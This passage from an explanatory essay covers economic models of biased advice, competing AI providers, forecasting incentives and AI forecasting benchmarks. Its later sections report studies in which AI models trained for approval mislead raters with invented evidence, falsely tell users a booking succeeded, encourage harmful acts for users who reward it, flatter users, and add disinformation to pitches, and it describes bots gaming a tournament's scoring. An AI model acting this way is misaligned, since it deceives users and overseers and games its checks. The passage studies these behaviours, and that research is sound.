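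Buyers can make sellers more honest by changing how they decide. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies two sellers who each know only the quality of their own product. Suppose each product has a 30% chance of being good, and the buyer picks the one more likely to be good as long as that chance is at least 50%. If the rival is honest, an honest seller makes a sale 25.5% of the time, while a seller who uses the lenient rule from the phone example makes one 42% of the time, so each seller has a reason to stop being honest. Teja and colleagues proved that a buyer who commits to a suitable decision rule beforehand can always make honesty an equilibrium and get the best possible result. In this example, the buyer could refuse any product that a seller hasn't proved to be good. A seller then gains nothing by being lenient, because a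 50% chance no longer earns a sale. The rule is hard to stick to, though, because the buyer must turn down even a product that is 90% likely to be good.

### When biases cancel out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) has the most optimistic result about AI. It proves that a user can do almost as well with several biased providers as with one whose interests exactly match the user's. The result requires some weighted average of the providers' interests to be close to the user's, even if no single provider's interests are.

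Let u(a, y) be the user's benefit, on a scale from 0 to 1, from taking action a when the state of the world is y. Let U₁(a, y) to U_k(a, y) be the benefits to the k providers from the same action. The condition is that there are weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

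The number ε is the largest remaining mismatch between the weighted average and the user's interests. The weights must exist, but nobody has to know them.

In the paper's medical example, a doctor consults AI systems that belong to drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. Suppose there are three companies, and each gets a bonus b when the doctor chooses its drug. When their interests are averaged, recovery keeps its full weight and every drug carries the same bonus of b/3, because each drug has exactly one maker. The averaged bonus therefore doesn't favour any drug, so ε is zero even though all three systems are biased.

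Collina and colleagues have three main theorems, which differ in how the user behaves:

1. The user consults every provider and makes the best use of what they reveal. If a perfectly aligned adviser could have led her to her best action, then in every equilibrium she does at least as well as with that adviser, minus 2ε.
2. The user is less calculating. She honestly reports her current estimates as she talks, and then chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(λ × its estimated value), so she usually picks a good option but sometimes slips. She still gets close to the best possible result if her information and the providers' overlap enough for each to be less useful once the other is known. Her losses come from the mismatch, from errors in her estimates and from her slips, which cost at most ln(number of options)/λ.
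3. The user tries out all the providers and then deals only with the best one. She does at least as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser, minus 2ε, without any further assumptions about who knows what.

The third theorem has a short proof by contradiction. Suppose that in some equilibrium the user does worse than the theorem allows. Any provider could then win her over by switching to the policy that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. No provider wants to switch in equilibrium, so each must like the current outcome at least as much as the one that is best for the user. The current outcome must then also score at least as well on the weighted average of the providers' interests. But that average almost matches the user's own interests, so the current outcome can't be much worse for her, which contradicts the assumption. With ε at 0.05, she loses at most 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1.

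Collina and colleagues also tested whether suitable weights are likely to exist. They gave one model 100 reworded versions of the same instructions and had it judge moral dilemmas or rate films under each version. The best weighted mixture had about half the squared error of the best single version on the dilemmas, and roughly a quarter on the films. This is encouraging, but rewording instructions produces errors closer to random than the consistent bias a commercial interest would cause. The simple average did worse than the best single version on films, so averaging several chatbots' answers is not enough. In small simulations of the third theorem, with up to six providers, users never fell below the guaranteed level, and most gained noticeably when a second provider joined the first.

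### What the guarantee depends on

The proof no longer applies if users can't evaluate providers. A provider gains by becoming honest only if the user notices and switches, and few savers would have noticed that ChatGPT's limit for deposit protection was out of date. Collina and colleagues assume that the user knows how each system behaves and draws correct conclusions from what it tells her. Experiments can test how closely real people match these assumptions.

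Providers also have to commit to a policy. Collina and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that a company trains a model at great expense and then releases it with fixed weights. But a provider can change a model's instructions overnight, as xAI has done with Grok, and the behaviour users learned to trust may disappear. Collina and colleagues accept that theoretical models without commitment may suit AI systems better as those systems keep more memory and change over time.

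For competition to inform people, providers must also respond to one another. Collina and colleagues give an example with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, in which the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge's interests are exactly the sum of the two lawyers' interests, so the biases cancel. But suppose each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer recommends acquitting every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge combines both reports and is right two times out of three, the same as if she had convicted everyone without listening. A user who consults several chatbots may be in the same position if each company designed its system without considering the others.

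Finally, the biases have to offset one another. In the medical example, they do not fully offset when the best treatment is no drug at all. No company then gets a bonus, so the average of their interests leans towards prescribing something. More competitors reduce this lean, from b/3 with three companies to b/10 with ten, because each company cares only about its own drug.

Adding competitors doesn't help against a bias that all providers share. Each AI company wants the user's next question to go to it rather than to a rival, and these preferences offset each other much as the drug bonuses do. But most AI companies also want people to use AI more. Suppose every provider gains b whenever a worried user asks a chatbot another question instead of ringing a doctor. Every weighted average then contains the full b, regardless of the weights or the number of providers. The best constant still leaves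 an error of b/2 on each option, so ε is b/2 and the guarantee allows the user to lose up to b. A shared interest in advertising revenue or in giving agreeable answers would have the same effect.

Collina and colleagues also assume that providers care only about what the user does, not about who advised her. Real companies earn much of their money from being chosen. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, study platforms that compete for users by choosing which AI model to offer, and in their examples a wider choice of models can make users worse off. In one example, two groups of equal size use two platforms. One model scores 0.90 with the first group and 0.35 with the second, and another scores 0.85 and 0.80. The platforms choose different models, each group goes to the one it prefers, and users get an average of 0.85. Then a third model becomes available that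 is fairly good for everyone. Both platforms switch to it, and the average falls to 0.84. The loss is tiny, but it happens even though no platform is trying to mislead anyone and users judge quality perfectly.

### Many users with different interests

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis from a single user with fixed interests to many users who want different things. They find that the outcome depends on whether providers can treat users differently. The new condition is that each provider's interests can be separated by user, and that each user's interests are close to a weighted combination of what the providers want from that user.

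If providers can set a separate policy for each user, then in every equilibrium each user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser who has the information that all the relevant providers share. If each provider must use one policy for everyone, the same condition allows an equilibrium in which users learn nothing.

A simplified version of the paper's example shows why. Two providers advise two investors, Ann and Ben, who will invest only if they learn which investment is right. The first provider gains 1 if Ann invests well and 2 if Ben stays out of the market. The second gains 1 if Ben invests well and 2 if Ann stays out. If each provider must use the same policy for both investors, silence keeps both investors out and earns each provider 2. Telling the truth would inform both investors and earn each provider only 1, so both stay silent.

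With separate policies, the first provider can tell Ann the truth without telling Ben, and the second can do the reverse. Each gains by doing so whatever the other does, so both investors learn the truth and each provider ends up with 1. A similar trap hurt customers in the drug market, but here it helps the investors.

Users can also be safe under a single public policy, but only under a stronger condition, roughly that the relevant providers want all their users to do well to some degree. One new user whose interests don't fit can ruin this guarantee for everyone else, which can't happen with separate policies. The researchers tested both conditions on American survey data, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The weaker condition held fairly well, and held better as they added models, while errors under the stronger one were about 40% larger. However, the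 language models were answering survey questions, not competing for customers.

Critics of AI persuasion usually treat personalisation as a danger, because a chatbot that knows a user well can find the argument or compliment that works on that person. The theorem doesn't refute this concern, since it assumes that users can easily switch providers and that they know the policy they face, so flattery cannot mislead them. Collina and colleagues point out that a single adviser who can talk to each listener privately can exploit each one individually. Personalisation may therefore help users who compare providers and harm those who stick with one.

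### An adviser who expects a second opinion

In the models so far, listeners know what their advisers are trying to do. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) drops this assumption. Its client treats every recommendation as an honest but imprecise estimate and averages it with their own view. The adviser knows this, and knows that the client may ask a personal AI assistant for a second opinion. The adviser can predict the assistant's answer by asking the same chatbot the same question, but can't predict whether the client will ask.

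The adviser wants the client's final estimate to land as close as possible to a target T, which may or may not be the truth. M is the client's own first estimate, S is the assistant's answer and p is the probability that the client asks for it. A and B are the precision that the client sees in the adviser and the assistant, relative to the client's own first estimate. The adviser's best recommendation is

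T + (T − M)/A + Δ × (T − S),

where Δ = (1 + 1/A) × pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p] and t = B/(1 + A).

The first correction makes up for the client's starting view, and the second pushes against the assistant.

Suppose the truth is 60 and the adviser wants the client to believe it. The client starts at 50, the assistant will say 40, A and B are both 1, and the client asks the assistant half the time. Then t is 0.5 and Δ is about 0.31, so the adviser should say 60 + 10 + 6, or about 76. The client averages 50 and 76 and ends near 63, or, after consulting the assistant, averages 50, 76 and 40 and ends near 55.

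If the adviser honestly said 60, the client would end up believing 55 or 50, with an average squared error of 62.5 instead of about 15. The adviser instead states a figure that is wrong by 16 so that the client's belief is wrong by only 3 to 5. An auditor who checked only the adviser's statements would call this adviser inaccurate and prefer one who said 60, even though that would leave the client further from the truth.

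Of the 16 points of exaggeration, 10 offset the client's own starting view and have nothing to do with AI. The assistant's main effect is to add uncertainty. The adviser could bring the client to exactly 60 by saying 70 if it knew the client would not ask the assistant, or 90 if it knew the client would. Instead, it has to choose one figure for both cases, and in this example the damage is greatest when the client asks 60% of the time.

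The formula also applies to an adviser with something to sell. If the target were 80 and the truth still 60, the adviser would say about 122, and the client would end near 86 without the assistant and near 71 with it. The assistant brings the client closer to the truth, but the client still ends well above it, even though the assistant's own answer was too low. An assistant whose answers are harder to predict would be harder to counter, because the adviser can adjust only for the answer it expects.

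The model's main weakness is its assumption that the client does not realise advisers exaggerate. People do seem to average advice roughly as the model assumes, and participants in Liu and Sinchaisri's small experiment gave some weight to every source. But a client who realised that advisers exaggerate would discount their advice, and advisers might then exaggerate more. Liu and Sinchaisri also consider advisers who are penalised for departing from a reference figure, and these advisers move only part of the way towards 76. Reputation could create such a penalty, because a client who later learns that the answer was 60 may not rehire an adviser who said 76.

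## How the wish to look accurate distorts advice and forecasts

An adviser with nothing to sell and no cause to promote can still give distorted advice, because the answer that looks most reliable may not be the most accurate. Economists, weather services and AI companies all depend on a reputation for reliability. The wish to protect that reputation produces honest forecasts when someone scores every forecast in the right way and pays according to the score. It often fails to do so when clients rank advisers against each other or judge an answer before anyone knows the truth.

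### How to reward an honest forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. If she says 70%, she will score 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, so she expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90%, she expects 0.25. In general, someone who believes p and reports r expects a score of

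p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The second term is zero only when r equals p. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

Counting right and wrong calls lacks this property. Li, Li and Cong (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* that forecasts of 55% and 95% count as the same yes-or-no prediction. If the event doesn't happen, the first gets a Brier score of 0.30 and the second 0.90.

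A Brier score means little without a baseline. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21 without knowing anything about that day's weather. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with a base rate like this one or with prediction market prices.

### Why contests undo the reward

Suppose ten forecasters all believe the chance of rain is 70%, and only the one with the best score wins a prize. If all ten say 70%, they tie and each has a one in ten chance of the prize. A forecaster who says 90% instead wins outright whenever it rains, so her chance rises to 70% even though her expected Brier score gets worse. If the others copy her, someone can say 60% and win whenever it stays dry.

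Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, proved that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly the best choice in every situation. They cite the winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, who modelled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games, and then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

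Their remedy is a lottery weighted by accuracy. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning the prize is one half plus half the difference between their own score and the other's, where a perfect score is 1. If one says 80%, the other says 90% and the event doesn't happen, the first has a 58.5% chance of winning. Forecasters now do best by reporting what they believe, but the worse forecaster still often wins. Running a separate lottery for each of many independent events, and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, makes the best forecaster almost certain to win if there are enough events.

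*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that, contrary to a common assumption, exaggeration can persist in an ordinary contest even when it covers many events. Under some conditions, though, forecasts stay close to honest.

Developers of AI forecasters have found their own ways to gain points without knowing more about the subject. In a 2026 tournament, Metaculus asked entrants how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, and at first let them assign probability to fractions as well as whole numbers. On questions like this, some developers had their bots put all the probability in spikes on the whole numbers, which raised their scores. Human contestants, who enter forecasts by clicking on a screen, could not easily do the same.

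### Reputation without a scoreboard

Most advisers never face a scoring rule. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models news outlets whose readers can't tell how well informed each outlet is. Some outlets always know the truth, and others have imperfect evidence.

Suppose readers think there is an 80% chance that an accused minister is innocent. Over many such cases, a perfectly informed newspaper reports innocence 80% of the time. An honest newspaper whose evidence is right 90% of the time reports innocence 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so it reports guilt more often than the perfectly informed one. A reader who initially sees a 50% chance that a paper is perfectly informed lowers that to 43% after it reports guilt and raises it to 52% after it reports innocence. When the less accurate paper's evidence points to guilt, the minister is 69% likely to be guilty,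 but the paper looks better informed if it reports innocence.

Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains that this bias can arise even when outlets have no agenda and readers don't enjoy having their views confirmed. It weakens when readers can learn the truth elsewhere. If the truth about the minister always came out, the paper's best choice would be to report guilt, because getting the story wrong would expose it as the weaker kind of paper. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict less bias when independently owned outlets compete, and more bias in stories whose outcome stays unknown for some time, according to Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006).

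Reputation can also have the opposite effect when the adviser gives a number instead of choosing between two answers. Ottaviani and Sørensen studied experts whose clients later compare the forecast with the outcome in two 2006 papers. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, summarise the results as showing that experts who know their own ability tend to exaggerate, while those who don't know it hold back.

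Suppose the consensus is that the economy will grow by 2%, while an economist's own evidence points to 4%. She gives the two equal weight, so her honest forecast is 3%. If she knows how good her evidence is, she has a reason to go above 3%, because better-informed economists rely less on the consensus and clients associate bold forecasts with good information. If she doesn't know, she has a reason to go below 3%. Clients who hear 3% will work out that her evidence pointed to 4%, and since she thinks growth will probably be about 3%, that evidence will probably look wrong. She would rather they thought it pointed to 3%, so she forecasts 2.5%, halfway between that and the consensus.

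### What human forecasters do

Stock analysts appear to hold back from disagreeing with one another. *Experts' earning forecasts* compared the size of analysts' errors about company earnings with the size of their disagreements, which should be about equal if analysts work independently. The errors were about 7 times as large as the disagreements in the European Union, 10 times for companies in the S&P index, 20 times in Britain and Japan, and 40 times for American companies as a whole. Concern for reputation could explain these ratios, but so could analysts all relying on the same misleading company guidance. *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?* (2009) estimates that about 10% of analysts forecast against the consensus.

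A forecaster's career stage may also matter. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey, describes a model by Prendergast and Stole in which an expert receives new evidence in every period and wants to seem good at reading it. In the model, newcomers overreact to new evidence, while veterans underreact because a large revision would reveal that they had been wrong before. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found the opposite pattern in data on American economists, who made more radical forecasts as they became older and more established. Their accuracy also got worse.

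Daily feedback hasn't always kept weather forecasters honest. Silver (2012), in *The Signal and the Noise*, reports that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Forecasts from the US National Weather Service, a public agency, were well calibrated. Viewers blame a forecaster when they get soaked after a dry forecast, but they hardly notice when they carry an umbrella for nothing. A commercial channel can therefore protect its reputation by overstating small chances of rain.

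### When users check only the surprising answers

Users of AI systems may check answers just as unevenly, and Cheng and Reshidi show how that could make sycophancy profitable. In their model, a provider advertises how reliable its AI model is on, say, graduate-level mathematics. A user with a tax question can't tell how far that reliability extends to tax. The provider wants the AI model to look as reliable in her field as advertised, but gains nothing directly when the AI model agrees with her.

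Suppose a user thinks turnout at the last local election was 50%, and an AI model's evidence suggests it was 70%. Precision is one divided by the variance of a source's errors, so a source with four times the precision makes errors half as large. The user's view and the model's evidence on this subject each have a precision of 1, but the provider advertises 4 for the model. An honest answer gives the evidence a weight of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and comes out at 60%, 10 points from the user's view. A model as good as advertised would give the same evidence a weight of 4/(1 + 4), or 0.8, and answer 66%. More reliable models therefore tend to give answers farther from what users expect, so a less reliable model can resemble them by exaggerating.

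The provider chooses a reporting rule when it trains the AI model. Let t be the honest departure from the user's view, r the departure the model reports and α the probability that she checks the answer, which may depend on r. The provider's best rule minimises

D(Q‖P) + D₀ × E[α] + E[α(r − t)²]/(2v),

where E stands for an average over all answers.

The first part of this loss measures how easily someone could distinguish the spread of the model's answers, Q, from the spread that the advertised model would produce, P, and it applies even if nobody checks the answers. The second part comes from checks, because even honest answers from the weaker model tend to land farther from the truth. Each check adds D₀ to the loss on average, about 0.29 here, which cuts the odds the user gives to the model being as good as advertised by roughly a quarter. The third part is the extra loss when a check exposes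 a distorted answer. It grows with the square of the distortion, and v is the variance that would remain in the advertised model's estimates, here 0.2.

If the user never checks, only the first part counts. The provider's best strategy is then to stretch every departure by a factor of √(0.8/0.5), or about 1.26, so the 10 points become about 12.6 and the answer is 62.6%. If she checks everything, the best factor is 1.09 and the answer is 60.9%. The table shows the loss from three rules when she checks every answer.

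| Reported departure for an honest 10 points | Spread of answers | Being checked | Distortion | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 10.9 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 12.6 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

Cheng and Reshidi proved that complete honesty is never optimal for the provider, whatever the pattern of checking. A small exaggeration makes the answers look noticeably more like those of the advertised model, and the provider loses little by it because the loss grows with the square of the distortion.

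The distortion can change direction if the user accepts answers that match her view and checks those that surprise her. An AI can then make a check less likely by answering close to her view. In the turnout example, Cheng and Reshidi's condition guarantees some sycophantic answers if she checks nearly every answer that departs from her view but fewer than about 19% of those that match it.

Another worked case has a weaker model and a bolder advertisement. The evidence deserves a weight of 0.3, but the provider advertises 0.97. If the user checks a quarter of all answers, the provider's best rule exaggerates every departure from her view by about 19%. If she instead checks almost none of the answers she expected and up to a quarter of the surprising ones, she checks less overall, and flattery mostly replaces exaggeration. The best rule then moves about 85% of answers towards her view and exaggerates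 the rest.

The theory may help explain why sycophancy varies by subject. It predicts little sycophancy where the AI model is nearly as good as advertised. It also predicts little where the model has almost no information, because honest answers would all be close to the user's view and so reveal how little information the model has. The provider therefore benefits from making the answers more varied.

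The weakest assumption is that providers know how reliable their models are in each field and tune the answers to match. The theory also assumes that users know the reporting rule and draw correct conclusions from it. Training models for approval could produce the same flattery without providers planning it, so measuring sycophancy in real conversations isn't enough to show that providers are avoiding scrutiny.

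It is also unclear how many users check this way. Someone who only wants a good estimate has less reason to check a bold answer, because bold answers are more typical of a reliable model. Checking a surprising answer makes more sense when it would change the user's plans.

### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

AI forecasters have nearly caught up with human experts on short-term questions. Metaculus runs tournaments between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. It scores each question at 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), using the probability each team gave to what happened. A score of −20 means that the bots' probability was typically about 18% lower than the professionals'. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer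 2026. The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

De Neufville (2026) reported in August, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first, though he works with a company that makes such agents. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

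ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 its operator, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions drawn from prediction platforms. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked mostly alone, when research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. It applies less to the Metaculus tournaments, where professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots and can discuss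 them.

Markets are a harder test. ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price with each market question. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none demonstrably beat it after a correction for multiple comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each seemed to beat the market before that correction. Without the market price, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on an index where answering 50% every time earns 50. When shown the price, they scored 68.1, but repeating it would have earned 70.9.

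Some entries may do little more than repeat the market price. In one anonymous entry near the top of the table, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of it. This doesn't prove copying, because a system working independently could produce such forecasts if it used the same information as traders. But if leading AI systems do follow the market, they resemble the stock analysts who follow each other. A user who consults two such systems may then mistake a single market price for two independent opinions.

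Newer tests confirm the market's lead. In *ForecastGym* (2026), Tao, Li and Fan saved what four search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions in September 2026, then had four AI models forecast from those results. The market's opening prices had a Brier score of 0.215, not far below the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would score, but every model did worse. Where models fell furthest behind, missed public information accounted for almost three times as much of the gap as misread information. Changing the search service moved a model's score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models.

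Similar accuracy can also hide differences in how honestly AI systems report their confidence. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four AI agents on the tournament's 104 matches. The agents made similar predictions and could not beat the betting market, but they differed sharply in calibration.

### Which questions resolve soon enough

A track record can keep an adviser honest only if enough outcomes are known while clients are still deciding whom to trust. Suppose two forecasters predict events that each have a 70% chance, and one says 70% while the other says 90%. Their average Brier scores should differ by 0.04, but luck makes the gap on any single question vary by much more. About 84 independent questions are needed before the expected gap is twice its standard error. That takes about three months for forecasts of daily rain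 and 21 years for forecasts of quarterly growth. If the exaggerating forecaster says 75% instead of 90%, about 1,340 questions are needed.

Sports results, share prices, the weather and interest-rate decisions are the best subjects for building a track record because they resolve quickly, especially if an AI system forecasts hundreds of them at once. The questions in *ForecastGym* closed within 14 days, and ForecastBench can publish early results about 10 days after a system enters. Metaculus questions on company deliveries or stock-market listings resolve within a few months. That is still soon enough to compare providers, though developers may have replaced the model by then.

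Much of the advice people want can be judged only when it is too late, or never. A pension recommendation may take decades to judge. A forecast of what will happen if a party wins an election can't be scored if the party loses. Even if the party wins, nobody sees how the economy would have done under its opponents, so a claim about the party's effect can't be tested. Alexander reports that AI models tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that researchers are preparing a new test. To score claims about cause and effect, they are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

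Forecasts can also fail on questions that resolve quickly. Alexander notes that leading human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. For example, a forecast from the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems.

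## Tests on models: what approval training and instructions to sell do to their answers

Theory predicts that advisers will distort their answers when they gain more from seeming right than from being right. Researchers can check this on AI models by training a model for approval and comparing its answers before and after. They can also tell a model, without retraining it, that a sponsor wants to sell something, and count how often it tries to make the sale. Most of these tests record only what models write, not what the answers lead people to believe or buy.

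### Training on the approval of raters and users

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked a small model questions about long passages, each with one right and one wrong answer. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. The researchers then trained it with a reward model based on votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and earned $3 if they judged correctly and $1.50 if they didn't.

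After the training, readers accepted the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although the answers were barely more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both times, readers accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. Training with a second reward model, based on careful human ratings of the same task, had much the same effect. Results were similar in a test with computer programs, where students accepted 29.6% of faulty programs before the model's training and 47.9% afterwards.

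The untrained model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other, which made its errors easier to spot. The trained model kept its argument consistent and made up more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

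When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, its accuracy improved and it misled people far less often when it was wrong. The problem therefore came from the reward, not the training method. Raters given more than three minutes might have caught more errors, but many of the people whose votes and clicks train commercial chatbots probably spend less than that.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when they heard about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted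 to visit New York in such weather. In another task, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and the model learned to provide it.

Most real users wouldn't reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the second task with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognise these users from cues about their character and encouraged only them, giving everyone else sensible advice. This model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

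Attempts to prevent the damage had mixed results. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, it stopped the lies but left the model discouraging users from travelling, which is harder to detect. The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so it can show what a model learns from gullible users but not how many such users exist.

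The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 included the same kind of signal from real users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day. As in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the usual tests had missed the problem. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the results of its other behaviour tests generally looked good.

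In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But the update included several other changes, and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases, so the episode can't show that thumbs-up ratings alone make a model sycophantic. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

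The episode is better evidence about how a provider chooses between versions, because OpenAI gave trial users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model that behaves badly, even if trial users like it.

### Competing for customers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when messages compete for an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, the candidate's biography or the article.

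GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In training, a model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article. Each character commented on both and chose one, and the majority decided the winner. El and Zou compared two ways of learning from the results:

- In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the winning messages, and the losing ones are thrown away.
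- In text feedback, the model also learns to predict the characters' comments.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on new material. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked 1,024 messages per task for harmful content. The table gives all results as percentages. An untrained model competing against itself would win 50% of contests.

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
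|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales: contests won** | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| **Elections: contests won** | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| **Social media: contests won** | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
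| Disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most of the harms increased, but some of the increases are tiny. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, which El and Zou report as a 57% increase. That is about five more pitches out of 1,024, few enough that chance could explain them. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose 189%, from about 17 posts to 49, which is much harder to explain by chance. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell by 29%, even though the trained model won more contests.

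El and Zou's summary overstates the harms relative to the gains. It links a 6.3% increase in sales to a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure is a percentage-point difference from rejection fine-tuning, while the deception figure is a relative increase from text feedback. With text feedback, Llama's share of sales contests won rose by 5.9 points, or 12%, and its misrepresentation rose by 0.3 points, or 14%. The summary of the elections task likewise takes the gain from Llama and the harms from Qwen. In Qwen's social media posts, however, the harm did grow faster than the gain, since contests won rose by only 15%.

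The results also depend on what GPT-4o was asked to find. It counted a message as disinformation if the message contained a number that wasn't in the source, such as a death toll of 80 for a bombing when the article said at least 78. A false claim without a number would not have counted. It identified populism by phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which may be inflammatory but aren't necessarily inaccurate. In sales messages, it looked for unfair or deceptive practices, such as when one trained model described a watch case as soft silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou labelled 100 examples by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4o.

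To see whether the audience mattered, El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Disinformation on social media rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback and fell in the other three cases. Only the increases in misrepresentation and populism were reasonably consistent across both audiences.

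El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products and asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback over the untrained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% from the simulated audience. The statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, although the same people and products appear repeatedly, so the result is less certain than the test indicates.

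Deception can't explain much of people's preference for these pitches. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of this model's pitches for misrepresentation, so about one of the 49 would be expected to contain any. The model must therefore have won most of its extra choices with pitches that GPT-4o didn't flag. A firm might get nearly all of the commercial benefit without the false claims, but El and Zou didn't test this by training a model with a penalty for misrepresentation.

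### What a race to the bottom would require

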